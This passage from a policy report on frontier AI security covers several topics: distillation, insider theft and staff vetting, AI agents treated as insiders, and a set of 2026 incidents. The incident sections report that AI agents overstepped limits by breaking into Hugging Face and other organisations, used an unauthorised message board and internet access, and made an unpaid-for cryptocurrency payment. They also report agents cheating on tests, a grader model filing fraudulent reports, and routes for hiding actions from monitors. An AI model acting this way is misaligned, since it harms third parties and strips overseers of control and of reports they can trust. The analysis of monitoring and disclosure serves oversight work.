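There is better evidence that Chinese companies copy American models by distillation, training their own models on those models' outputs. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that AI companies based in China were doing this to US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

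Protecting the weights doesn't stop distillation, because distillation needs only the model's answers, which the company sells to customers. The company can monitor how customers use the model and limit how much each account can ask, and RAND includes both measures at SL3. But large legitimate customers also ask a lot of questions, so strict limits would cost the company business.

Distillation copies only some of a model's abilities and requires access to the model. It therefore matters most for models on sale, where it can reduce an American company's lead and give a rival less reason to risk a theft. Outsiders can't distil a company's unreleased research models, but the company still has to guard their weights.

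### How fast security moved in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both reassigned engineers to security in August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies can move people to security quickly when they feel they must. Growth was slower without such an emergency. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024.

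How much the reassigned engineers can achieve depends on the security level the company is aiming for. They can remove unnecessary access, track down stray copies of the weights and write software that lets colleagues use a model without copying it. Much of the work towards SL3 is like this, so a few months of extra effort could improve security significantly. For SL4, RAND calls for a security team with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, which engineers reassigned from training models are unlikely to have. SL5 also requires specialised hardware and isolated facilities, and a company that orders them only after an incident probably won't have them in time for the next one.

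## Cases of insiders, and the vetting of staff

The best-documented theft of AI secrets from a frontier company was by an employee, and he took no model weights.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer. They described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors have given totals ranging from more than 500 files to more than 1,000.

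Ding was also working for other companies. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered to make him chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company in China to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. They also said an intern used his Google badge while he was in China to make it seem that he was at the office.

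A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network and that he is appealing his conviction.

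An employee of a large, experienced company was able to copy secrets for about a year. The case doesn't show that the Chinese government was behind the theft, or that he could have taken a model's weights the same way. The sentence is a weak deterrent to someone who hopes to found a company on stolen secrets.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room around 30 September 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, which OpenAI estimated had happened about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he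 had no authority to attend meetings there. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

Prosecutors have charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

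Public statements about the case have gone further than the charge. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the arrest to a global race for superintelligence. But in November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At a hearing the following week, they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer's work computer would normally hold trade secrets, so finding them matters much more if the computer was personal. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

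Other court filings describe his ties to Saudi Arabia. According to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look up documents about executives' visits to the country. A member of the Saudi royal family he often communicated with had tried to hire him for an AI company about to start up there. Before his arrest he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh, though his lawyer points out that he also had an interview for US citizenship in November. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) quotes a filing in which prosecutors leave open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to take him back into custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to begin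 on 20 January 2027.

Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* reports that OpenAI says its own investigation identified him, and that it has found no sign that anyone improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. Finding a hidden recorder within about two days is good work. But if prosecutors are right that dozens of meetings were recorded, the recording may have begun well before that. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and protecting the weights doesn't keep such conversations secret.

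### Years of warnings

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters they weren't surprised. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns with top management and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security.

Their most specific complaint is that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the code could also see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off some thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Three of the people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

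OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

The critics are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. But OpenAI's reply is compatible with much of what they say. The company disputes how sensitive the shared code was, and says little about whether too many people could read it.

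Wide access for staff also helps outsiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account can reach whatever that employee can, even if the employee is honest. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

### How vetting works

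Before giving someone access, the employer confirms who the person is and checks their work history, criminal record, finances, and ties to foreign governments and companies. Heavy debts can make someone easier to bribe, and relatives in an authoritarian country can make someone easier to threaten. Once the person has access, the employer keeps checking for changes, such as a new outside job or an expensive gift. Restricting each person's access limits the harm they could do if both kinds of check fail.

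A case at Twitter shows why checking finances can be hard. Prosecutors said that in 2014 a Saudi official gave Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter manager, a watch worth at least $20,000, and later deposited $100,000 in a Lebanese bank account in a relative's name. An ordinary credit check in the United States would probably have missed that account. Abouammo passed on private details of users who had criticised the kingdom, and a jury convicted him in 2022. Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics* describes the payments and the case of a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, whom prosecutors accuse of looking up the data of more than 6,000 users. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia after his managers confronted him, and no court has tried him.

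| Person | Possible warning sign | Control that might have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ding | Posts at Chinese companies that he hadn't declared; use of his badge while he was abroad | Blocking uploads to personal accounts |
| Abouammo | Unreported gift and foreign payments | Fewer staff able to see users' private details |
| Alzabarah (accused, not tried) | Lookups of thousands of users | An automatic alert or a cap on lookups |
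| Alfozan (accused, pleaded not guilty) | Talks about a job with a Saudi royal | A lock on the conference room, and regular searches for devices |

Most of these signs appeared after the person was hired. Ding was hired in 2019 and began copying files three years later, so no check at hiring could have found the theft. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insiders, criticizes employers that verify someone's identity once and then trust them. He has a commercial interest in this view, but Ding's case supports it.

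A government can look much further into a person's life than a company can. For a US security clearance, investigators can draw on police and intelligence records, and officials judge everyone by a common set of published guidelines. The government then keeps checking people who hold clearances, and monitors what they do on classified networks. An American company needs a person's written permission to buy a background report on them. In most cases it can't require a lie-detector test, and it risks breaking discrimination law if it rejects people for their nationality when no law requires it to. It has much more freedom over its own computers and buildings, where it can restrict access and record what people do.

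The security part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for background checks on staff and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to unreleased model weights. A company can therefore reduce the number of checks by giving fewer people access.

A high-level government clearance usually takes months. If it took six, the forecaster who gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving within five years would still put the chance of finishing in time at 89%, under the assumptions of the earlier lead-time calculation. Vetting a few people is fairly quick compared with building a secure data centre, but an agency with a backlog couldn't clear thousands of AI staff at that speed.

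Companies also train staff to recognise an approach by a spy. OpenAI tells employees about a stranger who brings a child to the playground, befriends another parent and asks about work. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards and not to wear the company's logo outside the office. The leading AI companies have also begun hiring former intelligence officers, mostly for $200,000 to $500,000 a year. But The Straits Times quotes a security executive who says there aren't enough experienced people to meet the demand.

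Executives may be the hardest people to vet, because the security staff work for them. But a vetting programme that exempts executives leaves out the people who know a company's plans best. Aernout Reijmer, a former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a spy compromising a senior leader, though this is only his impression.

### Five insiders among 5,000 staff

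Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are hostile insiders. It screens everyone with a check that catches 80% of hostile insiders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The check catches four of the five hostile insiders but also flags about 100 innocent people, so only about one in 26 of the people it flags is hostile.

The company can't dismiss everyone the check flags. It could investigate them with a second, equally accurate check. If the errors in the two checks were unrelated, about three hostile insiders and two innocent people would remain under suspicion. But the errors will often be related. For example, both checks may flag an engineer with parents in Shanghai for the same reason.

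The company could instead let only 200 people reach the weights.

| Policy | Hostile insiders who can still reach the weights | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has access, no screening | 5 | 0 |
| Everyone has access, everyone screened | 1 | About 100 |
| 200 people have access, no screening | 0.2 on average | 0 |
| 200 people have access, those 200 screened | 0.04 on average | About 4 |

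If the 200 people with access are a random sample of staff, limiting access does more than screening everyone, and it puts nobody under suspicion. Doing both is best. If investigating each flagged person took two weeks, one investigator would need about four years to work through the flags from a company-wide check, but only about eight weeks for those from the group of 200. That difference matters a lot if transformative AI is near.

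However, a spy wouldn't choose a job at random. If two of the five managed to get into the group of 200, limiting access alone would leave two people able to steal the weights, which is worse than screening everyone. Screening the 200 as well would reduce the average number of spies with access to 0.4. A company therefore shouldn't substitute narrow access for vetting, but should use it to make thorough vetting of those who still have access affordable.

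The results also depend on how many hostile insiders there are. If 20 of 2,000 staff were leaking secrets, which is the upper end of Dean's guess for *AI 2027*, the same check would catch 16 of them and flag about 40 innocent people. More than one flag in four would then be correct. We can't tell from public cases which assumption is closer to the truth. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, told the Journal that catching one person means half a dozen more are out there, but gave no evidence for that number.

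To limit access, a company also has to know what it needs to protect. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, advises AI companies to start by listing their confidential data and who can access it. This costs little, and a company could do much of it in a few weeks. Such a list would also have shown how many OpenAI staff could read the shared repository.

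### The dispute over foreign staff

Some officials in the Trump administration would prefer a simpler test based on nationality. They see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. But the leading American companies all employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China.

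On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The decision covered only those two models, so the department could impose similar controls on a future model from any company. Officials had also considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept that idea out of the June executive order.

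A week before the letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 had directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting". That would give companies some of the vetting they can't get by themselves, since background-check firms have no access to intelligence files.

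For people with short timelines, one advantage of a ban on foreign staff is that it can take effect immediately. But it would have missed most of the known cases. US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, and Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before he started copying files. Alfozan was probably a permanent resident too, since people normally need permanent residency before they can apply for citizenship. Abouammo was a US citizen. The government could write a wider rule, but any rule based on nationality would still miss citizens who steal for money.

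A ban would also remove people who do safety and security work, and some of them might take their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

Homeland Security Newswire argues for a published, risk-based standard for vetting staff. The case for more scrutiny is strongest for staff who handle unreleased models, weights or source code. For example, someone who tests whether a new model can help design a biological weapon may see answers that are subject to export controls. A risk-based standard could require a thorough check for that tester and a lighter one for an engineer who works on billing, whatever their nationality. Foreign ties would still count, but as one factor among several.

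Publishing the standard would let companies start vetting people before a new model is ready, instead of negotiating with the Commerce Department after it has cut off their staff. Foreign intelligence services would also learn what kind of recruit is likely to pass, but the US government already accepts that risk by publishing the guidelines for its own clearances.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with a company account also has legitimate access that it could misuse. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive work as possible insiders. Models now run on the military's classified networks, but most of the government's rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover a model that leaks or sabotages something.

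The memo proposes measures based on those for human staff. Testers would try to provoke each model into misusing its access in the setting where it will work. Monitors would watch it continuously and block harmful actions, and further controls would limit the damage if it evaded both. The government would also define in advance what behaviour disqualifies a model and how to withdraw its access. The evidence that models might misuse their access comes mostly from artificial tests, and the memo acknowledges that they won't necessarily do so in real use.

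It also calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which goes too far. An agent has no debts or relatives to investigate, but a company can test it thousands of times and record everything it does. Agents that run on the same model are also much more alike than people are. Five people in a workforce of 5,000 might be hostile, but if 5,000 agents share one model with a hidden hostile aim, all of them might be. A test that catches 80% of such models would have a 20% chance of passing all 5,000 agents.

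Access limits therefore matter even more for agents than for people. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules for agents' permissions third in importance, while personnel vetting wasn't in their top ten. Agents can also help human insiders get around the limits on their own access. If an agent can read every project in a company, an employee may be able to ask it about projects the employee isn't allowed to see. An agent working for someone should therefore have no more access than that person.

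Vetting staff would lose some of its value if AI agents took over most of the research, because fewer employees would need to handle code and weights, and engineers who no longer understood the details would have less information to sell. But each remaining person could do more harm. Someone who directs a thousand agents could tell them to copy files or weaken a safeguard, and someone who runs the monitoring could switch it off. A company that expects automated AI research in 2027 doesn't have time to vet everyone thoroughly, but it could start with the few dozen people who can change what its agents are allowed to do.

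## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the measures

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody at the companies had told them to. In most of the cases with published details, the agents were trying to complete a test or a training task and went far beyond it.

These incidents are the closest thing to a field test of the companies' safety measures. They tested monitoring, internal safety testing and disclosure, but not background checks or the protection of model weights, because the agents had no human accomplice and weren't trying to steal a model.

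### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents running several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to Greenblatt, who helped investigate, about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, and agents then attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The date Hugging Face cut the agents off comes from the blogger Dubach, who took it from Hugging Face's report.

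| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff open an incident after agents overload an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
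| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they entered its production systems. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took eight days to raise the alarm, and did so only because agents had turned back to its own network. It disclosed its role two days later, so most of the delay before disclosure was in detection.

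OpenAI could have acted much earlier, because its staff had seen warning signs about six weeks before the breach. But the people who led the response to the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. They repaired the service and restarted the tests. OpenAI's published documents, including its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, had also mentioned early signs of agents misusing the internet, according to a company statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, but this didn't lead anyone to stop the tests.

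### Safeguards that OpenAI had but didn't use

OpenAI runs its commercial models with instructions, safety filters and automatic reviewers. It left these off in the July tests, which were meant to show what the models could do. It also didn't run the monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, although it already used them on many training runs and on most internal coding.

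OpenAI later found that its ordinary product settings could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. It also concluded that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the warning in May had not been enough. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

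By 26 August, five weeks after admitting its role, OpenAI required these monitors for all evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all training of those models with tools. The company extended an existing safeguard within weeks, which is fast enough to be useful even on very short timelines, but it did so only after a breach prompted it to.

This kind of monitoring may also become less effective. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

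Specialists disagree about what would have prevented the incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls would have stopped many of them. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't be enough as agents become more capable. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that earlier training had rewarded cheating that the automatic graders missed. OpenAI's own analysis gives this some support, since it found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating.

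Both groups could be right. Basic controls would help immediately, but a company that keeps rewarding its models for cheating will need ever stronger controls to contain them.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical account. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, but the period given in the report starts on 26 June. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI staff first saw the warning signs, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of its most important mistake.

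The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. That makes their findings on the week of the attack fairly trustworthy. But one critic objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

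METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR says investigators should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests narrower initial investigations to establish the basic facts quickly.

### How long others waited

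On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one) had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access in June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only on 10 September. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the case. If OpenAI discovered the access only during its review after the Hugging Face attack, much of the delay was in detecting it. If OpenAI knew earlier, it was slow to tell the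 government.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model made a payment with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the most recent, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

The table gives ranges where the sources name only a month.

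| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic's breaches, from April | Unclear | Unclear | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Unclear | 72–101 days until the government knew |
| Cryptocurrency payment, 26 June | 67–96 days | 12–45 days | About 110 days |
| Internet access during training, 20 September | Within a day | Up to 5 days | Up to 5 days |
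| Fraudulent grading reports, 6 October | Unclear | Unclear | At most 10 days |

OpenAI had probably become much faster at detecting incidents by autumn, since it was monitoring far more of its agents' activity. The quick detection of the autumn incidents on its list doesn't establish this on its own, because a list published in October leaves out any October incident discovered later. If a company found half its incidents within a week and the other half after three months, every October incident on its mid-October list would have been found within a week, even if the company had not improved at all.

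The cryptocurrency payment involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family. By the time the public learned of the payment, OpenAI had replaced that family with GPT-6 Astra as its flagship.

Outsiders sometimes found the evidence first. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

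The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised test edits by OpenAI's agents when it checked its own systems. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that readers never saw the edits. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May. Wikimedia's account came out in October, about five months after the outage.

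Sözcü reports that agents uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. OpenAI had anonymised the images before using them in training, so it couldn't work out whom to notify, and some of the people affected may never hear from the company.

In September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for future cases, under which it promises to publish simple incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer and have no fixed deadline, even though they generally involve third parties and so matter most to outsiders. There can be good reasons not to publish a security hole until its owner has repaired it, but they don't justify a delay in telling the owner.

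OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, which it warned could take months. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe case the company had found.

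### The pauses and the shelved model

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on some research tasks, including those where the models could execute code. It later paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) of models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the security work involved great cost and delay to its research.

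Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This reduced the chance of another breach, but the evaluations also help people find out how dangerous a model is. The pause doesn't seem to have slowed the company much, given the pace of progress METR found there in October.

OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and it closed the new escape routes they found. The company said it had found no route to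 the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

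OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it had been given.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a related test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.1, never did. The trouble with GPT-6.1 suggests that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, even when the same company trains both.

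OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new model was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and, by OpenAI's measurements, better at professional work. To judge what the delay achieved, we would want to compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

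Both of OpenAI's pauses ended before November, and the company was selling a new flagship model by the middle of that month. Some of the security work continued. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's 3 November announcement that it was planning another internal security sprint and more than quadrupling its rewards to outsiders who report critical flaws.

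### Did the measures work?

GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example for supporters of the measures. OpenAI wanted to sell the model but withdrew it after finding a problem during its own testing, even though no known law required it to. The companies also disclosed embarrassing incidents when their legal duties to do so were weak. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover these events.

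One company's disclosure may also have prompted another's. A company that reads about a competitor's accident has a reason to search its own records. Anthropic's disclosure came soon after OpenAI's, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Critics can reply that the measures were supposed to prevent such incidents. Both companies had published safety frameworks, yet their agents broke into other organisations' systems for months. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and outside researchers exposed the posts on the German wiki. OpenAI decided which weeks the investigators should examine, which incidents to publish and when it was safe to resume training.

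The critics have the stronger case on prevention. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is evidence that a test can stop a release, but the agents caused the Hugging Face attack during internal testing, and the main model involved was never meant for release. If the main danger comes from automated AI research, a safeguard that works only at release comes too late, because a company can still use a model in its own research while withholding it from customers.

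The supporters have a stronger case when it comes to what happened afterwards. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks, and in September it stopped a training run on the day a model reached the internet. Someone who expects transformative AI soon could reasonably conclude that internal monitoring is worthwhile now, and that companies should have it running before they start a dangerous test.

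We can't tell from any of this how many incidents the measures prevented, because nobody ran a similar company without them and blocked attacks rarely make the news. The closest we have to a controlled comparison is OpenAI's finding that its product settings made attacks more than 100 times less likely. That result comes from one test, reported by the company that designed the safeguards.

Counting disclosed incidents doesn't solve the problem either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's, since a company that publishes more detail will appear more often in such a list.

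### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese companies train similar agents under different rules, so they might seem to offer a comparison. In the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed accounts of misbehaving agents in their technical papers. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all describe agents that used a test environment's network access to look for answers elsewhere. Moonshot reports that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during training.

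DeepSeek gives the most detail. Its model attempted to forge official instructions, brought down internal systems and reached the code-sharing site GitHub, although the company had tried to block its access. But none of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident at another organisation, and no outside evaluator has produced evidence of either.

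Chinese developers may have had no such incident, perhaps because their agents are less capable or were tested differently. Or they may have had incidents that nobody has made public. China's rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws its model had found, but later removed it and said future findings would go through state databases.

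The Chinese system could inform a government faster than the American one does, if companies follow the rules. A Chinese regulator should hear of a serious incident even when the company wants to keep it quiet, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose what to disclose. But reporting an incident to Beijing doesn't warn a hospital or a government abroad. Colville also thinks victims in China are less likely to go public the way Hugging Face did. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a foreign organisation, that organisation might have to detect the intrusion and identify its source without help.

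## Records of what is spent on safety

Congress gives CAISI, the federal testing office, about $10 million a year. The companies' own spending on safety is much harder to find out, because very few rules require them to publish it.

### What companies disclose

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, listed what outsiders would need to know about automated AI research, including how each company divides its computing power between tasks and how its research staff is changing. IFP found that no law requires companies to disclose most of this, so they publish it to a limited extent or not at all. Even the breakdown IFP asks for might not show safety spending, because its example categories are kinds of training, other research and serving customers. METR's unfinished check at Anthropic might have provided a figure for that one company.

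If companies did publish totals, they would be hard to compare, because "safety" has no agreed definition in a company's accounts. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on computing power for research, including $20 million to study deceptive models, $80 million to train its products to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and $100 million on security and on monitoring its own agents. It could truthfully claim to devote 2%, 10% or 20% of its research computing power to safety, depending on which of these it counts. Headcounts have the same problem. When OpenAI and Anthropic moved engineers to security in August 2026, the moves increased their safety staff only if security counts as safety.

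Totals for philanthropic grants also depend on what counts as safety spending. For instance, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that reports on AI policy. That money could be counted as safety spending or as journalism.

### The budgets of the government testers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The official statement accompanying the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST at least $55 million for AI research and lets it spend up to $10 million of that through CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure because it adds half of a two-year government loan.

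| Figure | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's budget for 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| The same plus half of the loan, according to Transformer | About $15 million |
| House bill to put CAISI on a legal footing | $20 million |
| IFP's minimum, for a staff of 184 | $84 million |
| Estimate by the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | Closer to $100 million |

Obernolte proposed $100 million in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop.

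Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Together, these ratios imply that the UK spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on the institute. IFP's proposal would therefore bring US spending roughly level with Britain's.

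These sums are small compared with the industry's revenue. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in CAISI's $10 million in about 80 minutes and IFP's $84 million in about eleven hours. The government also spends far more on using AI than on testing it. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

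### Money without authority or people

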